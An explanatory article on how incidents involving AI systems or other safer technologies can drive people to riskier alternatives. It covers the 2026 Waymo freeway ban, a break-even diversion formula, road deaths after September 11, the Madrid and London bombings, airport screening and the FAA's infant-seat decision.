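# When AI incidents drive users toward riskier non-AI alternatives

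## How an incident can raise total harm by changing what people use

Reversion means giving up an AI system, or another newer technology, for an older alternative after an incident. When a crash, a wrong diagnosis or an alarming video makes the news, people stop using the technology involved, or a company or government withdraws it. They still have to get to work or find out what a rash is, so they turn to something else or go without. If the alternative is more dangerous, the reaction to an incident can hurt more people than the incident did.

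On November 5, 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

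Someone who would have taken one of those rides the next morning had to take a Waymo on slower city streets, order an Uber, drive, catch a train, or stay at home. Whether the ban made people safer depends on which of these they chose and how dangerous each option is compared with riding in a Waymo on a freeway.

Reversion is chosen when users leave of their own accord. It can also be imposed on them, either by a company that withdraws its system, as Waymo did outside California, or by a regulator that restricts it, as California did. One explanation for chosen reversion is algorithm aversion, the habit of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Imposed reversion is easier to study because the size and start date of the lost service are known. Sometimes there is also a stated condition for the service's return. California, for example, will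 lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults behind them. When users leave by choice, researchers have to infer how many left and why.

### Four conditions

Reversion raises total harm only if four conditions all hold. First, use of the system has to fall. Second, the lost use has to move to a riskier fallback instead of disappearing. The fallback is whatever people actually do once they stop using the system, including going without. Third, the fallback has to be riskier for the particular people who switch and for the tasks they used the system for. Fourth, the shift has to last long enough for the added harm to outweigh the harm that the reaction prevents.

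The first condition fails more often than news coverage of AI incidents might suggest. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, yet 65% had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites Pew Research Center figures in which chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% of adults in two years. Worry alone therefore does not make most people stop using AI. But reversion can occur even while total use rises, since some users may leave as a larger number arrive, and use might have grown faster without the incidents. The relevant measure is the gap between actual use and what use would have been without them.

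For the second condition, transport planners use diversion factors, the shares of lost passengers who move to each other mode of travel. Dunkerley, Wardman and colleagues (2018) pooled the evidence for the UK Department for Transport in *Bus fare and journey time elasticities and diversion factors for all modes*. In their central estimates, when a bus service loses passengers, 24% switch to cars, 16% to light rail, 14% to walking, 12% to taxis, 11% to trains and 4% to bicycles. The remaining 19% do not travel. Among commuters in big cities, only 10% do not travel, presumably because a commute is hard to skip. These are averages over a very mixed set of studies, and robotaxi riders may switch in quite different proportions. In a Los Angeles survey reported by LAist, 91% of respondents got around as drivers or passengers in private vehicles. This hints that stranded Waymo riders would use private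 vehicles too, but the survey did not measure what they would do.

On the third condition, robotaxis do better than human drivers on average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four metropolitan areas. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily-injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But the California order concerned freeways with roadworks, where the cars had failed repeatedly, and we can't tell from an average over all their driving how they compare with human drivers there.

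The fourth condition concerns how long the riskier travel lasts. A system that is off the road cannot repeat its error, and its maker has a strong reason to fix it. Those benefits may justify a week of riskier travel, but perhaps not several years of it.

### The formula

Comparing the harm from an AI system with the harm from its fallback requires rates, meaning harm divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as miles, trips, doses or consultations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it more abstractly as the opportunity for harm to occur. They point out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how much people use the system, and how much harm each use does.

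Dividing incident counts by exposure can change the apparent trend. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the monthly count of autonomous-vehicle incidents is roughly flat while incidents per million miles decline, although neither trend is statistically significant. The average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is hard to compare with the human-driver rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The incident count includes near misses and software faults that police would not record, and it covers several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California.

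Suppose good rates exist. Let D be the abandoned use, ra the harm rate of the AI system and rf the harm rate of the fallback. Let s be the diversion share, the part of the abandoned use that moves to the riskier fallback instead of not happening at all. Giving up the AI system removes D × ra harms. The uses that move to the fallback add D × s × rf. The difference is

change in harm = D × (s × rf − ra)

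In a hypothetical case, riders abandon 6 million robotaxi trips after an incident. Robotaxis cause 2 harms per million trips and ordinary cars cause 5, so the abandoned trips would have caused 12 harms. If 70% of them move to ordinary cars, those 4.2 million trips cause 21 harms, 9 more than if riders had kept using robotaxis.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even share, the diversion share above which total harm rises:

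s = ra / rf

In this example, the break-even share is 2/5, or 40%. At that share, 2.4 million trips move to cars and cause 12 harms, the same number the robotaxis would have caused. The number of people who leave, D, affects the size of the change but not its direction, which depends only on the diversion share and the ratio of the two rates. If the fallback is no riskier than the AI system, the break-even share is 100% or more, so switching cannot raise the total.

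When there are several fallbacks, the calculation uses a separate share and harm rate for each. Suppose that of the 70% in the example, 40 percentage points go to cars and 30 to trains, which cause 1 harm per million trips. The cars then produce 12 harms and the trains 1.8, so the net increase falls from 9 to 1.8. A study that measures only how many riders left, not where they went, could be wrong by a factor of five.

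Data on AI incidents alone will not include this added harm. Mengesha and colleagues categorize trends in AI harm, and use "Receding" for cases where both use and harm per use are falling, so further intervention may be unnecessary. A backlash that halves the use of a system and forces a repair would fit that category. The extra injuries would be counted in ordinary road statistics, where nobody would connect them with AI.

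### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a cancelled trip as pure gain, because it removes ra and adds nothing, so it leaves out the loss of whatever the trip was for. This omission is worse in medicine, where going without care can itself be dangerous. Skipped vaccine doses and unexamined symptoms therefore belong among the fallbacks, each with its own harm rate.

Harm to bystanders is missing too if the rates cover only users. California justified its ban by the danger to construction workers, whom a rider's safer journey does not help at all. Fallbacks differ a good deal here. Per kilometer driven in England, buses and lorries pose a substantially higher risk of death to other road users than cars do, and bicycles the lowest, according to *How does mode of travel affect risks posed to other road users?*. (A passenger who boards a bus that was running anyway adds no bus kilometers,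 so the figure for buses overstates what one more rider does.)

A backlash can also force safety improvements. Suppose the pause in the invented case leads to a repair that cuts the robotaxi's rate from 2 harms per million trips to 1.8. The repair makes up for the 9 extra harms after 45 million further trips. A large fleet can reach that volume quickly. Waymo's miles without a human driver rose from 170.7 million at the end of December 2025 to 200 million in February 2026, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*. But the repair has to work. Waymo had already suspended freeway service in May 2026 over construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the company updated its software in a six-week recall to handle road closures and construction better, and was about to return to Bay Area freeways at the end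 of July. The November incidents followed about three months later.

A rate per million trips also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake in the same hour, while human drivers make mistakes one at a time. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains that the cars ask for remote guidance at dead traffic lights, and that the failure had knocked out both the signals and the cellular networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the city's light rail and the regional trains also had to cut back service, so some of the fallbacks were failing too. A good average over quiet months gives little warning of such a day, and a regulator may reasonably want to guard against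 one even where the average favors the AI system.

### Why average rates can mislead

If Waymo's 92% reduction in injury claims held for the trips that riders gave up, the claim rate per mile in Waymo's cars (ra) would be 8% of the rate in ordinary cars (rf). Injury claims would then rise if more than 8% of the abandoned miles moved to ordinary cars. This threshold is very low, but it depends on two averages that may not describe the trips or people in question.

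*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a fair comparison has to match trips by geography, road type and operating conditions, as well as divide by miles. *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers* points out that drivers meet far fewer opportunities for collision per mile on a freeway than in a city. However, a collision at freeway speed is more often fatal. A rider whose Waymo now takes city streets because of the ban therefore faces a different risk per mile in the same car with the same software.

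The choice of unit also matters. In *Exposure-Based, 'Like-for-Like' Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012) calculated English death rates per hour of travel and found that walking, cycling and driving differed by only about a factor of three. Walking and cycling look worse per mile because each mile takes longer. For reversion, the whole trip is usually the best unit because people switch modes one trip at a time.

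The risk of dying on the road varies much more between drivers than between trips. *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?* (Evans, Frick and Schwing, 1990) shows why the familiar comparison of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air with 24 by road is misleading. The air figure counts passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road figure counts all deaths, including pedestrians, per vehicle mile. Road trips that compete with flights also mostly use rural interstates, which are safer than the average road. At the death rates of the time, a sober, belted 40-year-old in a heavy car was slightly less likely to die in 600 miles of rural interstate driving than on a flight of the same length. An unbelted, drunk 18-year-old man in a light car faced more than 1,000 times that driver's risk.

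Differences in driving risk can change whether a safety rule saves lives. *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) examined a proposed US rule that infants on aircraft must have their own seats, which would have led some parents to drive instead of paying for another ticket. The rule would have given some protection to infants whose families kept flying, so the paper calculated what share of all families flying with infants would have to switch to cars before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented. That share was 5.4% if drivers had 0.3 times the average risk per mile, about 12% at 0.2 times the average, and about 1% at the national average. Cutting the assumed driving risk by a third more than doubled that share because the result depends on the gap between driving and flying risk, which shrinks proportionally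 faster than the driving risk itself.

Which riders leave can also determine whether the reaction in the invented robotaxi example adds or prevents harm. If they are careful drivers who cause 2.5 harms per million car trips, half the average, the break-even share rises to 80%, and a diversion share of 70% prevents 1.5 harms instead of adding 9. If they are people who used to take a robotaxi home after drinking, and they cause 10 harms per million car trips, the reaction adds 30 harms at the same diversion share.

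Who stops using a service probably depends on whether they were forced to leave or chose to. A ban removes every user, so the service's average user is a reasonable guide to who leaves. People who leave by choice may not be typical users, and early users of a new technology may already be unusual. YipitData, a market-data firm, found that the Uber customers who started using Waymo in late 2025 were unusually heavy users of ride services.

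This difficulty also affects estimates of the road deaths that followed September 11, 2001, when some Americans drove instead of flying. American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* addresses part of it by comparing flights only with driving on rural interstates, the roads people would most likely have taken instead of flying, and by counting only the risk to drivers.

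## Driving deaths in the United States after September 11, 2001

After terrorists hijacked four airliners on September 11, 2001, Americans flew much less for several months, and some of them drove instead. Several research teams concluded that this shift to a more dangerous way of traveling killed hundreds of people, with estimates as high as 2,300. Another team found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody recorded who drove instead of flying, so every estimate compares actual road deaths with a guess at how many would have happened without the attacks.

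### Dread risk and the three steps

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attributed the shift to dread risk, a rare event that kills many people at once. People fear such events more than a steady toll of the same size. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) contrasts the attacks with preventable medical errors, which by the figures he cites kill 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. Few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this.

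Gigerenzer considers three explanations. Humans may have evolved to avoid events that kill many people at once after a single experience, because such a loss could doom a small band of hunter-gatherers. People may not know that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. Or they may feel in control behind the wheel, although passengers have little control and usually feel little fear either. Gigerenzer thinks none is sufficient by itself, and his argument doesn't depend on which is right.

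The argument is that people flew less after the attacks, drove some of the miles they would have flown, and died in greater numbers because driving is more dangerous. According to Science News' *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll*, the psychologist David Myers predicted in December 2001 that extra driving would cause about 800 more deaths in 2002.

### How Gigerenzer built his baseline

Airline passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December than in the same months of 2000. To estimate how much people drove instead, Gigerenzer had to rely on federal estimates of all the miles Americans drove, whatever the reason for the trip. He looked separately at rural interstate highways, where much long-distance driving takes place.

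| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Same, rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The jump in driving after September 2001, and its greater size on rural interstates, fit the hypothesis well. Gigerenzer also reads the last row as a return to normal, but the figures support this reading less. Each figure shows growth over the year before, so the last row compares driving with months that were already unusually busy. If total driving in late 2000 is set at 100, it was 102.8 in late 2001 and, after growing another 0.5%, about 103.3 in late 2002. At the earlier growth rate of 0.9% a year, it would have reached only 101.8. Driving was therefore still above its earlier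 trend when, by his count, the extra crashes stopped.

To count those crashes, he compared each month's total with the average for the same calendar month in 1996 to 2000. Monthly totals had been very stable in those years. They ranged from about 2,500 fatal crashes in February to 3,500 in August, and the largest deviation from a month's average over the five years was typically about 115. His first paper on the subject, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered only October to December 2001. It estimated 353 deaths above this baseline, more than the number of passengers on the four hijacked planes.

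The 2006 paper extended the count to a full year. In the eight months before the attacks, there had already been nine more fatal crashes a month than the five-year average, so Gigerenzer added nine to each month's expected number. That left 317 extra fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the first nine months of 2002, for a total of 1,505. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 deaths. He compared this with the 256 people aboard the four planes.

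This method counts every death above the baseline as that of someone avoiding air travel. A comment on the 2004 paper, subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, objects that national totals can't show this. The extra deaths might have been among people who never meant to fly. Gigerenzer calls the number an estimate and accepts that a non-experimental study cannot rule out every other explanation.

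### Higher estimates for the same three months

Two other teams found nearly three times as many extra deaths in late 2001 as Gigerenzer did. Sivak and Flannagan, who also wrote the American Scientist comparison of flying with driving on rural interstates, projected the expected toll from trends in the earlier months of 2000 and 2001. Actual deaths exceeded that projection by 1,018, or 9%, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Gigerenzer had found 353 extra deaths for the same months, so the two baselines differ by about 665 deaths.

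Sivak and Flannagan were skeptical that people had driven the routes they would have flown. If they had, the additional deaths should have been concentrated on rural interstates. Travel on those roads was 4% higher than expected, but deaths there were only 1% higher. Local roads accounted for 45% of the increase in deaths, and pedestrians and cyclists for a disproportionate share. If business travelers had driven alone instead of flying, driver deaths should also have risen relative to passenger deaths, but they did not. The researchers suggest that many people who would have flown took different trips instead, driving with their families for leisure.

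Some evidence does suggest that people drove instead of flying. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, cite an analysis by the psychologist Jonathan Baron that found fatal crashes involving out-of-state drivers rose more than those involving local drivers. Out-of-state drivers are more likely to be on trips that could replace a flight.

In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, the Cornell University economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) made the most elaborate estimate, using a regression to remove the effects of time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. Their main safeguard was to compare private vehicles with commercial ones. Truck drivers face the same ice and roadworks as everyone else, but they have no reason to drive more because other people are afraid of flying. Only deaths involving private vehicles had gone up. The Cornell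 Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005) quotes Blalock calling this comparison the most important thing the team did.

The published paper estimates 327 additional driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. Other figures in circulation come from earlier versions. In March 2005, the Cornell Daily Sun reported 1,200 deaths, and a 2005 working paper by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon gives 344 a month and about 2,170 in total.

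The monthly estimate of 327 deaths is more reliable than the total of 2,300. Over three months, it gives 981 deaths, close to Sivak and Flannagan's 1,018, so about 1,300 of the 2,300 would have occurred after December 2001. The regression adjusts for each calendar year separately, which absorbs any change that lasted through all of 2002 or 2003, so the 327 is based entirely on the last three months of 2001. The total also requires an estimate of how quickly the effect faded.

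Blalock and colleagues then asked how many of the 327 deaths extra driving could explain. Deaths had risen by 8.5%, and additional vehicle miles accounted for 4.8 percentage points of that. The calculation is

327 × (4.8 / 8.5) ≈ 185 deaths a month

One possible cause of the other 142 deaths a month is that people drove worse. Blalock and colleagues mention a study by Stecklov and Goldstein in which fatal accidents in Israel rose by 35% on the third day after terrorist attacks. The study covered 63 attacks and adjusted the accident figures for changes in traffic volume, according to Princeton University's *Study offers insight into social impacts of terror attacks* (2005), so more driving cannot account for the rise.

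This split is rough. It assumes that deaths rise in proportion to miles driven, which overstates the effect of extra driving if much of it was on rural interstates, since those are safer than average. But the mileage figures include commercial vehicles. If trucks drove no more than usual, private driving must have risen by a larger percentage than total driving, and it would explain more of the deaths.

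### Stress as a rival explanation

Ayton and colleagues report that Su, Tran and colleagues challenged the second and third steps in 2009. Su's team agreed that Americans had flown less but found no significant national increase in miles driven or traffic deaths. They pointed out that between 1970 and 2004, miles driven in a given month were on average 2.91% higher than in the same month a year earlier. The rise of about 2.9% in late 2001, which Gigerenzer had treated as a surge, was therefore ordinary.

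When Su and colleagues divided the country into three regions, they found a significant increase in deaths only in the Northeast, where most of the attacks had taken place. Driving had not increased significantly there, but citations for alcohol- and drug-related traffic offenses had, and only in that region. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. If they are right, the extra deaths did not result from reversion, meaning people driving instead of flying.

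Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data for each state and Washington, D.C. In the last three months of 2001, people drove on average 27.2 more miles a month than a year earlier, compared with an average increase of 9.9 miles for the same months in the previous five years. There was no such excess in the first eight months of 2001. They also objected that Su and colleagues had tested for a rise in driving with only nine data points, three months in each of three years. That test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that driving did not increase.

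The state figures also suggest that increased driving explains the rise in deaths better than stress does. Deaths rose most where driving rose most, whereas if stress had been the main cause, they should have risen most near New York. Driving rose most in states with many miles of major highway per inhabitant, including states far from the attacks. Closeness to New York had a weaker effect on driving. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer call the stronger factor "driving opportunity", meaning that frightened people drive more only where it is practical.

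Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's evidence leaves considerable room for other causes, and they accept that stress may have contributed. The correlation between extra driving and extra deaths was 0.42, so differences in driving account for less than a fifth of the variation in deaths between states. Deaths per mile also rose, by 4.2% nationally and 10.7% in the Northeast. More miles alone would not have changed that rate. People may have driven both more and worse, as the split by Blalock and colleagues implies.

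Nobody disputes the fall in flying. Some people probably drove instead, since driving increased most on rural interstates and in states well supplied with highways. The number who died as a result is much less certain. Blalock and colleagues attribute 185 deaths a month to extra miles, which would total about 555 by the end of 2001, but that figure includes deaths from any additional driving that didn't replace a flight. Data from the immediate aftermath don't narrow the range. Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, compared the 20 days after September 11 with the same days in 2000 and 2002. The death rate hardly differed, though minor injuries were more common than in 2000.

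### Madrid and London

Later attacks on public transport in Europe show that people's response depends heavily on what they can use instead. On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, as Gigerenzer's argument predicts, but contrary to his argument they did not drive more. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that road traffic and fatal highway accidents both fell.

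López-Rousseau suggested that Spain had less of a car culture and that decades of terrorism had made a single attack less alarming. Car registrations partly support the first suggestion, since Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 inhabitants in 2004 and the United States had 808 in 2001. The second looks weaker because Londoners had also lived through decades of bombings and still reacted.

On July 7, 2005, bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in London. Ayton and colleagues used data from earlier years to predict how much people would have traveled without the attacks. Through March 2006, passengers made 55.6 million (7.1%) fewer Underground journeys than predicted. Disrupted service can't explain most of the drop, because the Underground was running fully again by August 4. Over the same period, a survey of major roads found 10.6% more cyclists than predicted.

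Cycling in London is far more dangerous than taking the Underground. In 2004, there were 152.7 deaths per billion trips by bicycle and 9.44 by Underground, and most of the Underground deaths were suicides or followed deliberate trespass on the line. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were injured or killed, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties did not rise, which is consistent with people's limited opportunity to drive. Only 11% of people working in central London drove to work, parking was scarce, and drivers had to pay £8 to enter the center on a weekday.

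This could happen even if very few of the missing passengers took up cycling. About 1.1 million people entered central London by Underground each day, and 18,000 by bicycle. If the two percentages applied to these groups, there was about one new cyclist for every 40 passengers who stayed away. The Underground had averaged 119 injuries a year, so 7% fewer journeys would have prevented fewer than ten. Nearly all of the 214 casualties would therefore be a net increase, even if only a few percent of the missing passengers switched to cycling.

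It is less certain whether the bombs caused those casualties. Cyclist casualties were already 35 above the prediction in the first half of the year, and the difference between the two halves is statistically significant, but not by a wide margin. Ayton and colleagues also concede that their data cannot prove that any individual switched from the Underground to a bicycle.

They also defend the travelers on the grounds that nobody knew in the weeks after an attack whether more would follow. A man tried to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks after September 11, and four more bombers tried to attack London's transport two weeks after July 7. Avoiding planes or trains looks foolish partly because we know that those attempts failed.

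### Airport screening

The attacks also led to security measures that made flying slower and more tiresome, which could push people into cars even if they were not afraid to fly. Simon told the Cornell Daily Sun that the team's research on road deaths could not distinguish between the effects of fear and inconvenience. US air travel fell sharply for four or five months, and a smaller decline lasted beyond that. Brian Pearce of the International Air Transport Association concluded that the lasting decline may reflect a greater sense of danger but probably also reflects the added inconvenience.

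*An assessment of the impacts of inspection time* simulates how the inconvenience of security inspections could affect airlines' share of the travel market. On the routes it considers, airlines have 49% of the market when inspections take ten minutes and 32% when they take about two hours, roughly the situation just after the attacks.

In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) measured how screening checked baggage affected passenger numbers. Congress required airports to screen all checked baggage by the end of 2002. Because airports started at different times, the economists could compare those that had begun screening with those that had not. Screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6% overall and by about 9% at the 50 busiest airports.

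To check whether demand happened to be falling for some other reason when airports started screening baggage, the economists looked at connecting passengers, who board the same flights but do not go through security again when they change planes. Their numbers did not fall. Airlines also did not raise fares or cut flights in response to baggage screening. The decline in air travel was steepest, at about 16%, on trips of less than 500 miles from the busiest airports, where driving is most practical. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal employees had little effect on how many people flew.

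A 6% drop in demand for flights is plausible given what people will pay to save time. If screening adds half an hour and travelers value their time at $25 an hour, it adds $12.50, or 3.8%, to the $330 that a typical one-way journey costs in fare and time combined. Earlier research suggested that each 1% rise in cost reduces demand by at least 1.6%, which gives a fall of about 6%.

Baggage screening cannot explain the deaths in Gigerenzer's count, because the busiest airports introduced it from September 2002 onward, just as the 12 months he counted were ending. Earlier security measures might explain some of them. Airlines told passengers to arrive up to two hours before takeoff, and screeners searched some carry-on bags by hand. These measures began at most airports at about the same time, so comparing airports cannot separate their effect from the effect of fear.

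A regulator in Britain may also have pushed travelers from trains to cars. After a fatal train crash at Hatfield in October 2000, it imposed speed limits that caused long delays. Ayton and colleagues cite claims that frustrated passengers switched to driving and that some died on the roads. As with the proposed rule on infant seats in aircraft, a measure meant to make the safer form of travel even safer could have cost lives by leading people to avoid it.

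Blalock and colleagues also estimated how many road deaths baggage screening caused. By their estimate, screening prevented 3.2 million air trips in the last three months of 2002. Each trip involved 2.7 boardings on average, and their September 11 research had linked every million fewer boardings to 15 more road deaths. Multiplying the three figures gives about 129 deaths. They call this a very rough approximation, and it is probably too high for that quarter because it applies the full 6% decline to all three months, although by their count 33 of the 50 busiest airports did not start screening until January 1, 2003. The figure of 15 deaths per million boardings may also be too high for ordinary times, because stress may have caused some of the road deaths after September 11.

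## Why US regulators did not require seats for infants on aircraft

Since 1953, US rules have let children under two fly on an adult's lap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, agrees that an infant is safer strapped into a child seat, but it has declined to require one. A child seat has to go on an aircraft seat, and the FAA has argued openly that if parents had to buy that extra seat, so many would drive instead that the rule would cause more deaths on the road than it prevented in the air.

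### Three deaths and a proposed rule

According to the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), child seats could have saved three infants in US airline accidents between October 1979 and August 2011. The first struck a bulkhead and died when a jet crashed on takeoff in snow at Denver in November 1987. The mother survived. The second was one of four infants held on laps when a DC-10 that had lost its hydraulics cartwheeled on landing at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989. Parents lost hold of two of the infants. A passenger went back into the burning aircraft and rescued one, but smoke killed the other. The third infant died near Charlotte, North Carolina, in July 1994, in a part of the cabin where everyone else survived.

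Jan Brown-Lohr, the chief flight attendant at Sioux City, described that landing to Congress in August 1996 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *H.R. 1309, Child Safety Restraint Systems Requirement on Commercial Aircraft*, 1997). She had told parents to put their infants on the floor before impact, as her training required. Outside the wreck, she met the mother of the boy who died, who had followed that instruction.

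The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, called for mandatory infant restraints in 1990 and again in 1995, after the Charlotte crash. The airlines' trade association also petitioned for a mandate in 1990 but withdrew the petition in 1995 at the FAA's request.

### The FAA's reasoning

The FAA set out its case in a 1995 report to Congress, which an official, Peggy Gilligan, summarized at the 1996 hearing. If families paid full fare for the infant, a trip would cost them about $200 more. The study predicted that 27% of families would still fly, 53% would stay home and 20% would travel some other way. Over ten years, the rule would save at most five infants but cause a net increase of 82 deaths, because driving puts everyone in the car at greater risk and a child seat protects only the infant.

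In this forecast, 73% would give up flying, including 20% who would switch to a riskier way of traveling. The diversion share is therefore 27% (20/73). In the infant-seat debate, the families who switch are usually given as a percentage of all families flying with infants, as they are below.

According to the 2011 update, an average of 2.2 paying passengers accompany each infant, so a ticket for the infant would raise the party's total fare by 45%. The FAA assumed that a third of families would then drive if the trip was under 500 miles, 22% at 500 to 749 miles, 15% at 750 to 999 miles and 5% at 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Over ten years, that would move 11.3 million family trips, or 14.2% of the total, to the road and add 6.39 billion vehicle miles.

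For the road risk, the FAA started from 11.4 deaths per billion vehicle miles, an average for cars and other light vehicles on interstates. It doubled this because the families would have 3.2 people in the car, twice the usual number, then trimmed the result to 21 because passengers face less risk than drivers. It multiplied by 0.53 on the grounds that parents drive more carefully with children aboard, and added a little for pedestrians and cyclists. This gave 11.3 deaths per billion miles:

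6.39 × 11.3 ≈ 72 deaths in ten years

Over 15 years, the same method gives 115 deaths, while the FAA expected the rule to save one infant every 10 to 15 years. Flying had become much safer since the three crashes. US airlines had 25 deaths per 100 million occupants from 1987 to 1994, compared with 0.3 in the four years before the update.

One of these steps counts the lower risk of interstate driving twice. The FAA credits the figure of 0.53 to Newman and colleagues, the pediatricians whose break-even calculation for this rule appeared earlier. In their paper, 0.53 is the relative risk of driving on rural interstates, which the FAA had already taken into account by using interstate death rates. Their factors for the drivers are 0.7 for age and 0.6 for not drinking, which multiply to 0.42. Using 0.42 instead lowers the FAA's estimate from 72 deaths to about 57, still far more than the one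 infant saved.

The assumption about how families respond to price is a bigger weakness. The FAA concedes that researchers have not established precisely how many travelers switch between flying and driving when fares change. It defends the figure of one-third partly by noting that 95% of trips under 500 miles are already made by road. But families who fly such distances have already decided against driving, perhaps because they are in a hurry, so other people's preference for driving is a poor guide to what these families would do if flying cost more.

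### How few families would have to drive

The break-even share that Newman and colleagues calculated avoids this problem because it does not require a forecast of how many families would drive. Their central figure of 5.4%, within a likely range of about 5% to 10%, is based on an estimate that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year, close to the FAA's 1995 figure. If each abandoned flight led to 200 extra miles of driving instead of 300, the break-even share rose to 13%. For distances below 135 miles, driving was safer than flying, because most of a flight's risk does not depend on its length.

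The table shows the change in total deaths over ten years, with each of the three estimates scaled in proportion to the share of families who switch. A minus sign means the rule saves lives.

| Families who switch to driving | FAA, 1995 | Newman and colleagues, 2003 | FAA, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | −4 | −1 |
| 1% | −1 | −3 | +4 |
| 5% | +17 | 0 | +24 |
| 10% | +39 | +3 | +50 |
| 20% | +82 | +11 | +100 |
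| Break-even share | about 1% | 5.4% | about 0.2% |

The estimates differ widely even when the same share of families drives. The 2011 update assumes longer drives than Newman and colleagues do, averaging about 560 miles, and a higher death rate per mile. Newman and colleagues also used air death rates from 1982 to 2001, which overstate the risk a family now avoids by not flying, so their break-even share of 5.4% is too high today. If the rule saves only one infant in ten years, as the FAA later assumed, their road-risk figures give a break-even share below 1%.

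None of these totals includes injuries. Turbulence can throw an infant out of a parent's arms, and a case described at the hearing involved a seven-week-old whose skull was fractured that way. But car crashes cause about 85 serious injuries for every death, and the FAA estimates in its update that the rule would cause about 1,400 more serious injuries on the road over ten years.

### The NTSB's rebuttal

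The NTSB thought the FAA had greatly overestimated how many families would drive. Barry Sweedler, who directed its office of safety recommendations, told the hearing that airlines would try hard to keep price-sensitive customers worth billions of dollars. In 1990, the airlines' association had testified that carriers would offer families an acceptable fare rather than lose the adults' tickets as well. Gilligan replied that no airline had promised to do so. The FAA's study predicted 17 more deaths over ten years even if infants paid only a quarter of the full fare.

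In August 2004, NTSB staff presented evidence of what had happened on the roads when Americans flew less. Their slides, *Safety Recommendation A-95-51*, compare the annual number of domestic airline passengers from 1980 to 2002 with the miles driven in cars and light trucks and the deaths of people in those vehicles. Air travel fell in 1981, when air traffic controllers went on strike; in 1991, the year of the Gulf War; and in 2001 and 2002.

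Road deaths fell by 3.5% in 1981 and by 5.9% in 1991. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of airline passengers fell by 8.3% and road travel grew by 4%, but road deaths rose by only slightly more than 1% and injuries fell by 8.7%. Deaths among vehicle occupants under five fell by 12.4%, even though the number of children that age grew. The staff concluded that even in these extreme cases, the link between lost air travel and harm on the road was "not clearly apparent." They added that risk varies between drivers, vehicles and trips, so the extra miles driven after 2000 are weak evidence about families with infants.

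This comparison could not have detected the effect the FAA predicted. The predicted 82 deaths in ten years come to about eight a year, and nearly 43,000 people died on US roads in 2004, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). Ordinary changes in the economy or in seat-belt use would hide a difference of one death in 5,000. Both 1981 and 1991 were partly recession years, when road deaths tend to fall anyway. Annual totals can also hide a short rise, such as the hundreds of extra deaths several teams found in the last three months of 2001.

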